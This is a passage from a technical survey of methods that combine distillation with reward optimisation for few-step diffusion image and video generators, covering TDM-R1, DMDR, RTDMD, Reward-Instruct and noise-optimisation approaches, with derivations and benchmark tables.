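TDM-R1 (Luo et al.) applies the reward less directly. It starts from a student made by Trajectory Distribution Matching (TDM), a relative of DMD that matches the student to the teacher at each of the student's sampling steps instead of only at the final image. A separate network is trained to turn scores into a differentiable reward, and the student follows that network's gradient instead of training on a denoising loss for the reward. Each round has four stages.

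**Deterministic rollouts.** The student generates a group of images for a prompt in its usual four steps and keeps the intermediate states. The real reward then scores the finished images. The value of an intermediate state is the average reward of the images it can lead to. With a random sampler, the score of one finished image is a noisy estimate of this average. For example, if a state leads to correct spelling 60% of the time, its value is 0.6, but a single image scores either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.49. With a deterministic sampler, each state leads to only one image, so that image's score is the exact value of every state before it.

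**The surrogate reward.** The next stage trains a diffusion model p_φ to act as the reward for noisy states. DPO expresses a reward through the ratio of two likelihoods, and Luo and colleagues apply the same idea to a state x_k on the student's path. Its surrogate reward is, in simplified notation,

r̃(x_k) = β log( p_φ(x_k) / p_ref(x_k) ) + β log Z

where p_ref is a reference copy of the same network. In practice they add more noise to x_k and compare denoising errors. The surrogate reward is high where p_φ removes the noise better than the reference does.

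To train p_φ, each group is split into images with a positive advantage and the rest. Each side's total is the sum of its images' surrogate rewards, weighted by the size of each image's advantage, so images far above or below the average count most. The Bradley–Terry loss trains p_φ to give the better side the higher total. If one of four images is correct, its weight is 1.73 and each of the others has a weight of 0.58. The weights on each side add up to 1.73, so the unknown log Z cancels, as in DPO.

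This is still a denoising loss, which makes the images of few-step students blurry, but it does no harm here because p_φ never has to produce an image in four steps. The reference is a moving average of p_φ. A frozen reference would restrict reward improvement too much, and an exact copy of p_φ taken at a bad moment could make an error permanent.

**The fake score.** An auxiliary network trains on the student's latest samples, as in DMD.

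**The generator update.** The student then minimises

−r̃(x_k) + β_g · KL( student ‖ teacher )

averaged over its steps. The KL term has the same kind of gradient as in DMD, and the gradient of the reward term runs through p_φ and its reference into the student's own sample.

Luo explains why few-step TDM needs a learned surrogate even though the score is already known. In iTDM, a single sample can replace the average over all samples that lead to a noisy point, because that point is fixed and the network's response depends only on it. In TDM, the gradient passes through the generated sample, which remains tied to the noisy point made from it. Using that one sample in place of the average would give a wrong gradient, so another network has to learn the average.

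### Results of TDM-R1

With GenEval as the reward, TDM-R1 raised a four-step student of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.61 to 0.92 on that benchmark. Nearly all the improvement came from skills the student had lacked:

| GenEval category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Counting | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Colours | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Position | 0.23 | 0.93 |
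| Attributes on the right object | 0.44 | 0.91 |

Since GenEval was also the training reward, the held-out metrics are better evidence that image quality didn't decline. On DrawBench, a set of varied prompts, ImageReward rose from 0.99 to 1.11 and UnifiedReward, another preference model, rose from 3.30 to 3.55. PickScore, the aesthetic score and a measure of technical quality barely changed, and none of them fell.

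In a separate run with text accuracy as the reward, accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.95. All five held-out metrics improved again, and GenEval rose from 0.61 to 0.67 although it was not used in training.

TDM-R1 looks much safer than Lin and colleagues' method, whose students got worse on every held-out metric when they learned to spell, but the comparison is not direct. Lin and colleagues measured HPSv3 and ImageReward on the text prompts, where overdone lettering does the most damage, whereas the DrawBench prompts used for TDM-R1 mostly test other things. The students also came from different distillation methods. Still, GenEval2 scores, which come from a separate set of prompts, fell in all three of Lin and colleagues' measured runs, while TDM-R1's GenEval score rose. The difference in anchors is a plausible cause, because TDM-R1 keeps matching its student to the teacher throughout training.

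The surrogate network can also generate images. Running it for 80 evaluations gives a GenEval score of 0.89, slightly below that of the four-step student trained with it. A network can therefore be a good reward model without being the better generator, and Luo and colleagues compare this result with similar findings for language models trained by DPO.

TDM-R1 was also applied to the six-billion-parameter model Z-Image, with HPSv3 as the reward. HPSv3 has a gradient, but TDM-R1 used only its scores.

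| Model | Evaluations | HPSv3 (trained on) | GenEval | Text accuracy | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image | 100 | 7.32 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 19.98 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 4 | 9.13 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 20.28 |
| Z-Image with TDM-R1 | 4 | 9.90 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 20.45 |

The TDM-R1 student leads in every column, including those for rewards it didn't train on. Part of its lead over Z-Image-Turbo may come from running Turbo, an eight-step model, for only four steps. The table also has no row for a TDM student of Z-Image before reward training. Distillation alone can raise scores like these, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from reward training.

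Luo and colleagues cite people's yes-or-no reactions as a reason for their method, but their experiments get scores from benchmark programs and reward models. Human votes would be slower to collect and noisier, and each round of training requires scores for new samples.

### Which parts of the loop matter

Luo and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the loop and compared the training curves. Replacing the deterministic sampler with a stochastic one slowed learning and lowered the final score, which supports their argument about exact values for intermediate states. Using a frozen reference for the surrogate also lowered the score and made training less stable.

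The simplest alternative is to drop the surrogate and add DGPO's loss directly to TDM's distillation loss. The score improved modestly at first, far less than with TDM-R1, and later declined as the images blurred. The distillation loss was active throughout, so matching the teacher isn't enough to prevent blurring when a student is trained with a denoising loss on its own outputs.

In another variant, the surrogate was a reward model that DGPO had trained beforehand and that stayed frozen. The reward then grew more slowly and levelled off lower. This is close to aligning the teacher first. If p_ref is the original teacher and β equals β_g, tilting the teacher's distribution by the surrogate reward gives

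p_teacher · exp( r̃/β_g ) ∝ p_teacher · p_φ / p_ref = p_φ

so the student is simply distilling the aligned model p_φ. Luo and colleagues suggest two reasons why a surrogate that keeps learning does better. It trains on the student's current samples, whereas the frozen one learned from a different distribution, and it can adapt to whatever the student is still getting wrong.

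## Training on distillation and reward together

Like TDM-R1, many methods keep the distillation loss while training the student on a reward, but they often use an ordinary reward model instead of a learned surrogate.

### The tilted teacher

Suppose the target is the teacher's distribution tilted by the reward, p*(x) = p_teacher(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z, and the student minimises the reverse KL divergence to it. The logarithm of p* is a sum of three terms, so the divergence is too:

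KL( student ‖ p* ) = KL( student ‖ teacher ) − (1/β) E[ r(x) ] + log Z

DMD already minimises the first term on the right. The second term is the average reward of the student's samples. The constant log Z does not depend on the student, so its gradient is zero and training does not require its value. The student can therefore learn from an aligned teacher without anyone training a network to represent that teacher.

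In the earlier bell-curve example, where the reward is the number itself and β = 1, tilting moves the teacher's centre from 0 to 1. If the student's curve is centred on m, the distillation gradient is m and the reward adds −1, so the total gradient is zero at m = 1 and training stops there.

Distilling a perfectly aligned teacher would give the same result as joint training. In practice the two differ because joint training applies the reward to images the student itself generates. Joint training also avoids reward training on a many-step model. When DMDR compared the two on Stable Diffusion 3, joint training did better, though its lead on the held-out benchmark was small.

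The identity also replaces the poor anchor with the teacher. The penalty now measures the student's distance from the teacher, so a composition that distillation made rare can in principle become common again. But the reward and the penalty are both averages over the student's samples, so a composition that never appears in those samples produces no gradient.

### Guidance as a hidden reward

*Diff-Instruct++* (Luo, 2024) was the first to align one-step generators this way. Like DMD, it compares student and teacher at every noise level, using a fake score.

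Averaging the distillation term over noise levels changes the meaning of β. Noise blurs the difference between student and teacher, so the term pulls the student toward the teacher less strongly than in the exact formula. In the bell-curve example, an even average over all noise levels halves the pull, and the student stops at 2 instead of 1. The weights given to different noise levels therefore matter as much as β.

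The paper's most useful result extends the link between guidance and tilting to distillation. Take as the reward the log-ratio of an image's probability with the prompt to its probability without it, averaged over noise levels. At each noise level, the gradient of the reward is s(x_t, c) − s(x_t), the difference between the teacher's two scores. The total gradient is then proportional to

s_fake − [ s(x_t, c) + (1/β) ( s(x_t, c) − s(x_t) ) ]

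The bracketed term is the guided score with strength w = 1/β, so distilling a guided teacher already combines distillation with a reward for matching the prompt. Stable Diffusion's default guidance scale of 7.5 corresponds to w = 6.5 and β ≈ 0.15, a strong tilt toward that reward. The algorithm adds a preference reward and weights the two rewards separately.

With ImageReward as the training reward, the best one-step student scored 1.24 on ImageReward and 28.48 on HPSv2, using captions from COCO, a standard image dataset. Its HPSv2 score was higher than those of SDXL, DMD2 and its teacher, PixArt-α. Luo reports that the aligned model still makes simple mistakes.

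### Weighting the distillation loss

Early in distillation, a four-step student produces incoherent images that a reward model can't score reliably. DMDR, the method of *Distribution Matching Distillation Meets Reinforcement Learning*, therefore introduces the reward gently. In its first stage, it multiplies each sample's distillation gradient by exp(r/β), where r is the sample's reward and β is the highest reward in the batch. The reward model scores only the finished four-step image, and no gradient passes through the reward model.

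The weights differ only mildly. If the best image in a batch scores 0.30 and another scores 0.24, their weights are 2.72 and 2.23, so the best image counts 22% more.

The weighted gradient still targets the ordinary teacher, not the reward-tilted one this stage is described as matching, because it is zero whenever the student's score equals the ordinary teacher's. In the bell-curve example, a student centred on 0.5 would move to 0 under any positive weights, although the tilted teacher is centred on 1. The weights can matter only because a real student never matches its teacher exactly, and they determine which errors it corrects first. That would explain why a run with weighting alone improved faster than plain DMD and then levelled off. The paper attributes the plateau to the limits of the teacher's distribution.

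Two further techniques deal with the poor overlap between student and teacher early in training. LoRA modules in the teacher's score network pull the target toward the student's current images, and their strength falls to zero during training. Early training also compares images mostly at high noise levels, where the two distributions are similar and the comparison mainly concerns global structure.

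### Adding the reward itself

The later stage adds a direct reward loss:

L = L_DMD + λ L_reward

Here λ plays the role of 1/β. DMDR accepts several kinds of reward loss and uses ReFL (reward feedback learning) by default. ReFL backpropagates the reward's gradient from a predicted clean image into the generator. In many-step models, memory usually limits ReFL to the last few denoising steps. A few-step student predicts a clean image at every step, so the gradient can reach the earliest step.

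On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, HPS was 28.84 after the first stage. Joint training then raised it to 32.11 with ReFL, 31.45 with GRPO and 30.84 with DPO. The DPG-Bench score, which was not used as a reward, rose from 82.4 to between 85.0 and 85.3 in all three cases.

The results depend on the balance between the losses. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1 increased HPS by 0.8 and lowered DPG-Bench from 85.30 to 85.04. At λ = 2, HPS was no higher than at 1, and DPG-Bench fell to 82.48, about the same as before the reward loss began.

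### What happens without the distillation loss

DMDR's central test starts from a student of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium after 1,000 iterations of DMD. One run continues with DMD only, another trains only on HPS with ReFL, and a third combines the two. The reward-only run reached the highest training reward by a clear margin, but its reward on test prompts levelled off and its DPG-Bench score collapsed. The combined run's test reward rose well above that of the DMD-only run, and its DPG-Bench score kept improving.

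This is good evidence that ReFL needs a strong restraint when training a few-step student, but weaker evidence that the restraint has to be distillation, because none of the three runs used a different strong penalty.

The collapse is also not inevitable. *Flash-DMD* trains on preferences between pairs of noisy latents. It draws four candidates from the same starting point, scores them with a reward model that reads latents directly, and applies a DPO-style loss to the best and worst. Preference updates alternate with distillation updates, because a weighted sum would apply both losses at once. Here are the results on SDXL after 2,000 iterations, all from the same distilled student:

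| Training | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.951 | 0.2322 | 0.296 | 0.3292 |
| Preferences alone | 0.980 | 0.2345 | 0.288 | 0.3284 |
| Five preference updates per distillation update | 0.981 | 0.2345 | 0.290 | 0.3275 |
| Equal numbers of updates | 0.914 | 0.2330 | 0.295 | 0.3284 |

Training on preferences alone did almost as well as alternating five to one, and HPSv2 fell slightly in all these versions. A pairwise loss on high-noise steps is gentler than training on a reward's gradient, and the runs took only about five GPU-hours. The final version adds an adversarial loss and trains longer, which brings ImageReward to 1.000 and HPSv2 back to 0.293.

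### How well DMDR works

These are DMDR's results on SDXL. CLIPScore and HPS were training rewards, while the aesthetic score and PickScore were held out.

| Model | Steps | CLIPScore | HPS | Aesthetic score | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 50 | 34.76 | 27.15 | 5.65 | 22.11 |
| SDXL with ReFL | 50 | 35.21 | 33.19 | 5.90 | 22.81 |
| DMD2 | 1 | 34.30 | 26.60 | 5.62 | 21.73 |
| DMDR | 1 | 35.62 | 32.01 | 6.12 | 22.85 |
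| DMD2 | 4 | 34.52 | 28.57 | 5.70 | 22.15 |
| DMD2 with PSO | 4 | 34.01 | 29.87 | 5.80 | 22.26 |
| DMDR | 4 | 35.49 | 32.98 | 6.03 | 22.71 |

DMDR's students beat both DMD2 and SDXL on every metric, and the one-step student does about as well as the 50-step model tuned on the same kind of reward. Oddly, the one-step student also beats the four-step one on everything except HPS, which suggests that these scorers measure something other than the fine detail that extra steps usually add.

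The PSO row comes from a rerun with the official code. Its PickScore gain matches the gain Miao and colleagues reported for offline PSO, but their online version gained much more. The table does not show which version the rerun used, so DMDR's lead over PSO may be smaller than it looks.

Gains are smaller on benchmarks that check an image's contents. The four-step students beat their teachers on GenEval by 0.02 for SDXL, 0.03 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 0.01 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The score for placing objects correctly fell for all three.

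The student's images also become less varied, though most of this loss comes from distillation itself. The perceptual distance between a student's images is 0.566 with plain DMD. DMDR lowers it to 0.555, or to 0.527 when λ = 1. A separate experiment with one-step students on ImageNet isolates the effects of guidance and reward. It uses classification accuracy as the reward and measures variety by recall, which is how much of the range of real images the model covers.

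| Guidance scale | Reward | FID | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | 2.13 | 0.64 |
| 1.5 | no | 5.20 | 0.48 |
| none | yes | 6.95 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | yes | 13.43 | 0.24 |

Guidance and reward cause the same kind of damage, and together they cause more than either does alone, as would be expected if guidance is itself a reward. Someone who adds a preference reward to a guided teacher may want to use weaker guidance.

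DMDR has also been used in practice, together with Decoupled DMD, to train Z-Image-Turbo. According to Huang and colleagues, Decoupled DMD treats the guidance part of the distillation loss as what drives generation and the matching part as a regulariser. No published comparison shows how much of Z-Image-Turbo's quality comes from the reward.

### A gradient for every step

ReFL follows the reward's gradient, while GRPO needs noisy steps. A sampler that adds noise at every step except the last can use both. In *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching*, Huang and colleagues build their method, RTDMD, on the identity for the tilted teacher and split the gradient of the average reward to fit this sampler:

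∇E[r] = Σ_k E[ r ∇ log π_k ] + E[ (∇r)ᵀ ∂G/∂θ ]

The sum runs over the noisy steps, and π_k is the probability density of step k. The remaining term covers the final step, where G turns the last noisy state into the finished image and ordinary backpropagation works.

A toy sampler with one noisy step and one final step shows why both terms are necessary. The noisy step produces y = θ + z, where z is standard Gaussian noise, and the final step produces x = y + θ. If the reward is x, its average is 2θ and the true gradient is 2. The policy-gradient term is the average of x·z, which is 1, and backpropagation through the final step with y held fixed also gives 1, so either method alone would give half the gradient.

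RTDMD controls the noise with a setting η. To reach noise level t, the sampler combines the predicted clean image x̂, the noise ε̂ that the student's prediction implies, and fresh noise ε:

x_t = (1 − t) x̂ + t [ cos(ηπ/2) ε̂ + sin(ηπ/2) ε ]

The squares of the two coefficients add up to 1, so the total noise has the correct variance for any η. Setting η = 0 gives the deterministic Euler sampler. Huang and colleagues use η = 0.9, where the coefficients are 0.16 and 0.99 and nearly all the noise is fresh.

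Ordinary GRPO adds different noise to every image at every step, so it is hard to tell which step caused a difference in reward. For each prompt, RTDMD randomly picks two of the three noisy steps. Only those two use different noise for each image and contribute to the policy gradient. At the third, all images in the group share the same noise.

The student first goes through 1,500 iterations of distillation. Because the student's intermediate states are noisy, the fake score has to learn from noisy samples whose distribution keeps changing. An extra consistency loss makes this easier by training the network's prediction at one noise level toward its average prediction after a small denoising step.

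Huang and colleagues tested the parts on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with four steps. All three scores were training rewards.

| Training | CLIPScore | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.282 | 22.51 | 0.294 |
| With ordinary GRPO on the noisy steps | 0.276 | 23.31 | 0.327 |
| With shared noise, two steps at a time | 0.284 | 23.45 | 0.346 |
| The same, plus backpropagation through the last step | 0.284 | 23.57 | 0.346 |
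| The full method without the consistency loss | 0.275 | 22.01 | 0.319 |

The hybrid gradient's backpropagation through the final step raised PickScore by 0.12 and left HPSv2 unchanged. Removing the consistency loss lowered PickScore by 1.56 points, so an accurate fake score seems to matter far more than a complete reward gradient.

When trained on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with HPSv2 and CLIPScore as rewards, RTDMD beat the guided teacher at 100 evaluations on all five metrics. Among the held-out metrics, RTDMD scored 22.86 on PickScore, against the teacher's 22.32, and 1.30 on ImageReward, against 1.08. RTDMD can also use non-differentiable rewards, but only through the policy-gradient term. For the four-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2, a newer image model, the rewards were HPSv2, CLIPScore, PickScore and GenEval.

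| Model | Steps | HPSv3 | ImageReward | GenEval (trained on) | GenEval2 | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 4B | 50 | 11.70 | 0.85 | 0.763 | 0.221 | 0.613 |
| FLUX.2 9B | 50 | 11.69 | 1.00 | 0.757 | 0.356 | 0.743 |
| FLUX.2 4B, official student | 4 | 12.93 | 1.05 | 0.772 | 0.240 | 0.638 |
| FLUX.2 9B, official student | 4 | 13.30 | 1.20 | 0.781 | 0.357 | 0.757 |
| FLUX.2 4B with RTDMD | 4 | 15.58 | 1.37 | 0.905 | 0.276 | 0.686 |

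The preference scores far exceed even the larger model's. The GenEval score rose by 0.13 over the official four-step student, but the score on the harder GenEval2 rose by only 0.04. The larger model remains well ahead on GenEval2 and on text. Much of the GenEval gain therefore looks specific to that benchmark, and alignment did not make up for the difference in model size on harder tasks.

### Making the two losses agree

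Adding two losses works badly when they push the student in opposite directions. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GDMD*, avoid this by scoring the distillation update instead of the image. A DMD gradient is equivalent to regression toward a target:

x_target = x_0 + ( s_teacher − s_fake )

GDMD decodes this target into an image and compares its reward with that of the student's current sample x_0. A DiffusionNFT-style loss moves the student toward the target if the target's reward is higher and away from it if the reward is lower. Comparing the scores at different noise levels, or with different versions of the fake score, gives several candidate targets for one sample. GDMD thus uses the reward to evaluate the directions that distillation produces, not to add new ones. It also keeps the ordinary DMD loss, at ten times the weight of the DiffusionNFT-style loss, and needs no initial training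 stage without rewards.

GDMD distilled Stable Diffusion 3 Medium into a student using CLIPScore and HPS as rewards. The student scored 1.27 on ImageReward, which was held out from training. Distillation alone scored 0.97, distillation with ReFL 1.01, with GRPO 1.13 and with DiffusionNFT 1.16. In a user study, people preferred GDMD's images to DMDR's in 63% of comparisons on quality and 56% on agreement with the prompt.

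That ReFL result comes from a rerun of DMDR that performed much worse than the original. The DMDR paper reports a student 0.31 PickScore points above the teacher, but the student in Dong and colleagues' rerun is 0.67 points below it. Huang and colleagues copied the rerun's figures into their table, so RTDMD's large lead over DMDR also depends on the rerun. RTDMD's lead over GDMD is more reliable but smaller, with an ImageReward of 1.30 against 1.27.

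The scale of the gradients can be as much of a problem as their direction, because the distillation gradient changes size during training and a fixed reward weight may be too weak at one point and too strong at another. *R_dm* (Fan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the difference between the teacher's score and the fake score as a reward for each noisy step, then normalises it within a group of samples, as GRPO does with ordinary rewards. It also multiplies the other rewards by a factor that follows the size of the distillation term. This scaling made DMDR's training more stable as well.

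Even with no other reward, normalisation lowered FID from 24.94 to 23.07 in a test on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. With HPS and CLIPScore added, the four-step student reached an HPS of 30.37, compared with 29.50 for a rerun of DMDR with GRPO and 30.35 for the 50-step teacher tuned with FlowGRPO. Because the whole loss is a policy gradient, training can also reuse old samples. Updating the generator twice per batch halved the number of samples and still gave an HPS of 30.00.

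### Pixels and latents in video

Most reward models look at pixels, so the reward's gradient has to pass back through the decoder before it reaches the latents where distillation takes place. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Lightning*, argue that this mismatch makes the losses conflict. They measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients for a four-step student of Wan2.2, a video model with 14 billion parameters:

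| Reward model | Network shared with distillation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | no | −0.14 |
| Latents | no | −0.06 |
| Latents | yes | 0.41 |

A cosine of −0.14 between the two gradients is a mild conflict. If the gradients have equal length, each cancels 14% of the other's progress at that cosine and adds 41% to it at a cosine of 0.41.

Their method uses adversarial distillation instead of DMD. A frozen video model trained on human preferences is the backbone for two heads, one that gives the reward and one that distinguishes real videos from generated ones. The second head starts as a copy of the first, so some agreement between their gradients is built in and doesn't by itself prove that the videos are better.

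The reward's weight depends on the discriminator's loss L_D:

λ = exp( −max(0, L_D − 0.5)² )

The reward has its full weight at a loss of 0.5, when the generated videos look realistic to the discriminator. Cheng and colleagues report that the weight falls to 0.37 at a loss of 1.5, when the discriminator can easily tell the videos from real ones. A moving average smooths out sudden changes.

These are VBench results for generating video from text with Wan2.2. Cheng and colleagues ran all the students themselves.

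| Model | Evaluations | Text alignment | Motion quality | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 80 | 97.34 | 79.59 | 69.48 |
| DMD2 | 4 | 91.46 | 72.53 | 64.38 |
| DMDR with a pixel reward | 4 | 96.14 | 71.85 | 68.57 |
| Reward Lightning | 4 | 97.26 | 77.48 | 68.71 |
| Reward Lightning | 1 | 92.54 | 70.16 | 62.83 |

DMDR's pixel reward improved text alignment and visual quality over plain DMD2 but did not improve motion. Memory use may be part of the reason. In a test of training efficiency, the pixel reward models processed at most one low-resolution frame, which cannot show movement, while the latent models processed at least 81 frames at 720p.

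In comparisons between four-step Reward Lightning videos and DMDR's, human voters preferred Reward Lightning's 41% of the time and DMDR's 24%, with the rest tied. Against the original model, which uses 80 evaluations, the votes were nearly even, at 30% to 26%.

The latent reward also helps other distillation methods, though less. In image-to-video generation, it raised the overall score by 0.8 points for a DMD2 student and by 2.3 points for the shared-backbone student. Sharing a backbone therefore seems useful, but a latent reward model provides some of the benefit even without a shared backbone.

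### Can rewards replace distillation?

Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025) take the opposing position in *Rewards Are Enough for Fast Photo-Realistic Text-to-image Generation*. They argue that a detailed prompt and human preferences together narrow the range of acceptable images so much that generation is mostly a search for images with high rewards. On this view, the distillation loss is just a compute-intensive regulariser. They criticise Diff-Instruct++ and its successor Diff-Instruct\*, which both add a reward to a distillation loss. Weijian Luo, who wrote *Diff-Instruct++*, also co-authored *Rewards Are Enough*.

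Researchers who reimplemented Diff-Instruct++ found that the reward's gradient was far larger than the distillation gradient throughout training. With HPSv2.1 as the reward, the student collapsed despite the distillation loss. The researchers also found artefacts such as repeated objects and stray text in earlier papers' sample images, which they attribute to reward hacking.

Their own method, R0, later renamed Reward-Instruct, starts from the teacher's weights and runs the network for four steps. It has no fake score and does not match the teacher's distribution. Three things restrain it instead:

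- a penalty on the squared distance between the student's weights and the teacher's
- a random amount of fresh noise at each sampling step during training
- several rewards at once, each with its gradient scaled to the same length

The last of these relies on the idea that reward models have different weaknesses. An artefact that fools one scorer will probably not fool the others, so images that all of them rate highly tend to be good. Here are the results with Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the base model:

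| Model | Steps | HPS | ImageReward | CLIPScore | Aesthetic score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25 | 30.19 | 0.81 | 34.28 | 5.87 | 29.11 |
| Diff-Instruct++ (rerun) | 4 | 31.83 | 0.72 | 29.22 | 6.09 | 55.52 |
| Reward-Instruct | 4 | 33.70 | 1.22 | 32.13 | 6.11 | 33.79 |

Reward-Instruct uses HPS, ImageReward and CLIPScore as rewards, so FID is the most informative column. Its FID is somewhat worse than the base model's and far better than the Diff-Instruct++ rerun's. Rewards with light regularisation can produce a working four-step generator, and training it takes less memory because there is no fake score.

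The evidence that distillation is a poor regulariser is weaker. If the reward gradient is far larger than the distillation gradient, the reward weight may be too high. DMDR's DPG-Bench score also fell when λ was too large, but not when it was smaller. Luo and colleagues do not show that a better-balanced Diff-Instruct++ would still collapse.

Reward-Instruct also keeps more of distillation than its argument suggests. One of its rewards is classifier-free guidance, whose gradient comes from the pretrained diffusion model. *Diff-Instruct++* showed that distilling a guided teacher implicitly optimizes this same reward, so Reward-Instruct drops the distribution-matching part of the distillation loss and keeps the guidance part. It also needs the penalty on the weights, because the generator collapsed without it even with several rewards.

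The choice also depends on how much variety matters. Luo and colleagues say that a lack of randomness is not necessarily a problem when the prompt is specific, but they do not measure how much the images for one prompt differ. Someone who wants a single good picture may agree with them. A user who generates four pictures and picks one benefits when the generator matches the teacher's distribution, and these reward scores do not measure that benefit.

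## Keeping the generator frozen and changing its starting noise

Giving a student better starting noise can improve its images without changing its weights. For a fixed prompt, a one-step student is a function g that turns a noise vector ε into an image g(ε), and some vectors lead to much better images than others. The same is true of a student with several steps if its sampler is deterministic. It is difficult to find good noise without losing the time that distillation saved.

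### Searching anew for every image

Best-of-N, the simplest search, has quickly diminishing returns. If the rewards of a prompt's images are normally distributed, the best of 8 is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 50 is 2.2 above and the best of 100 is only 2.5 above. The main advantage of best-of-N is that every candidate is an ordinary output of the student.

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, follow the reward's gradient instead. Starting from random noise, they repeat the update

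ε ← ε + η ∇ [ K(ε) + Σ_i λ_i r_i(g(ε)) ]

where η is the step size and the r_i are four reward models (HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and CLIPScore) with weights λ_i. After 50 updates, the method returns the highest-scoring image found along the way. In a many-step model, the gradient would have to pass back through every step, and it can explode or vanish on the way. With a one-step student, it passes through a single evaluation. DOODL, an earlier method for 50-step models, took 20 minutes per image with CLIPScore as the reward, while ReNO took 10 seconds.

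The term K(ε) = (d − 1) log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2, where d is the number of entries in the noise vector ε, keeps the vector at a typical length. SD-Turbo's noise has 16,384 entries for a 512 × 512 image. Random vectors with that many entries almost always have a length close to 128, where K peaks.

ReNO raised SD-Turbo's GenEval score from 0.49 to 0.62, although GenEval was not one of the rewards. Human voters preferred its images to SD-Turbo's in 77% of comparisons, and to those of 50-step SDXL in more than 60%. Optimising CLIPScore alone lowered the aesthetic score from 5.65 to 5.48, whereas optimising all four rewards together raised it slightly and improved the binding of colours to objects more than any single reward did. However, each image takes 20 to 50 seconds on an A100 GPU, and the search needs 15 to 50 GB of memory, depending on the model.

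*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a many-step model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and also optimises the fresh noise that the sampler adds at each of 50 steps. The aesthetic score rose from 5.37 to 5.75 after one minute of optimisation, 7.20 after three and 8.59 after five. Best-of-N reached 6.53 after ten minutes.

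Freezing the weights doesn't prevent reward hacking. When Tang and colleagues used brightness as the reward for the prompt "black duck", the duck turned white within 50 updates. They attribute this to optimisation reaching noise vectors that a Gaussian would almost never produce, on which the network's predictions are unreliable. Checking a vector's length can miss this problem. For example, a vector of 16,384 ones has a length of exactly 128, so K does not detect it. Tang and colleagues therefore cut the vector into short pieces, shuffle the entries many times and penalise means and covariances that random noise would rarely have. The vector of ones has a mean of 1, while random noise has a mean near 0. By their formula, the probability of such a mean is below e^−4000. With this penalty, optimisation was slightly slower, but the animals kept the colour in the prompt more often.

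### Screening candidates with a student

Searching over a many-step teacher's starting noise is especially slow because every candidate needs a full run. *ProxySearch* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tested whether the teacher's few-step student could screen the candidates. It gave both models the same 32 noise vectors for each of 100 prompts and compared how the resulting images ranked. The rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) reached 0.80 for simple image statistics such as brightness, but never exceeded 0.12 for CLIPScore, ImageReward or the aesthetic score. The student is therefore a poor predictor of which noise will give its teacher an image that people like.

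ProxySearch uses the student to screen starting noise for the teacher. The user specifies a target brightness and contrast, and the student generates a one-step image from each of 64 noise vectors. The 50-step teacher then generates images from only the 8 vectors whose student images came closest to the target, and a reward model picks the best one. Compared with picking the best of 8 teacher images generated from random noise, this brought the result 21–23% closer to the target with no detectable loss of reward. On the image model FLUX, it increased the evaluations from 400 to 464 and the time from 186 to 230 seconds. Running the teacher on all 64 candidates would take 3,200 evaluations.

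The result is mostly negative for preference alignment, because searching for images that people prefer still requires a full teacher run per candidate, and the slow model produces the final image anyway.

### Tilting the noise

In *Noise Hypernetworks*, Eyring and colleagues move the search into training. They train a network f once to shift any starting noise toward a better place, and the frozen student then generates the image from

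ε̂ = ε + f(ε)

The network also receives the prompt. The ideal result would be the tilted noise distribution,

p*_noise(ε) = p_noise(ε) exp( r(g(ε))/β ) / Z

If the student starts from noise drawn this way, its images follow the tilted distribution p* exactly. Every noise vector that produces an image x is weighted by the same factor, exp(r(x)/β), so the image's total probability is weighted by that factor too. In the earlier example with two pictures, 80% of the noise produces the picture with reward 0 and 20% produces the one with reward 1. Tilting the noise with β = 1 changes these shares to 60% and 40%, the same probabilities as tilting the pictures directly. Other noise distributions could produce the same images, but Eyring and colleagues prove that this one has the smallest KL divergence from ordinary noise.

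Let q be the distribution of the shifted noise. Bringing q close to the tilted noise means minimising

KL( q ‖ p_noise ) − (1/β) E[ r(g(ε̂)) ]

This objective has the same form as the usual one, except that the KL divergence compares two noise distributions. One of them is a standard Gaussian, whose density is known, and the student's very large Jacobian no longer appears.

### From the KL divergence to half the squared shift

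If the shift is invertible, the density of q at ε̂ is p_noise(ε) / |det(I + J)|, where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. Inserting the Gaussian density gives

log q(ε̂) − log p_noise(ε̂) = ε · f(ε) + ½‖f(ε)‖² − log |det(I + J)|

By Stein's lemma, the average of ε · f(ε) over Gaussian noise equals the average of tr J, the sum of the diagonal entries of J. Therefore

KL( q ‖ p_noise ) = E[ ½‖f(ε)‖² + tr J − log |det(I + J)| ]

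For a single entry with derivative a, the last two terms are a − log(1 + a), which is close to zero when a is small. Dropping them leaves a loss that is easy to compute:

L = E[ ½‖f(ε)‖² − (1/β) r( g(ε + f(ε)) ) ]

Suppose a student turns a single noise value x into g(x) = 2x, the reward is r(y) = 0.5y, and β = 1. The reward for a noise value x is then x. Multiplying the bell curve exp(−x²/2) by exp(x) gives the same curve centred on 1, so the tilted noise is ordinary noise shifted by 1. Minimizing the loss gives the same answer, since the loss for a constant shift a is ½a² − a, which is lowest at a = 1. The KL divergence is 0.5, exactly half the squared shift, because a constant shift has J = 0. The centre of the outputs moves from 0 to 2, and the average reward rises from 0 to 1.

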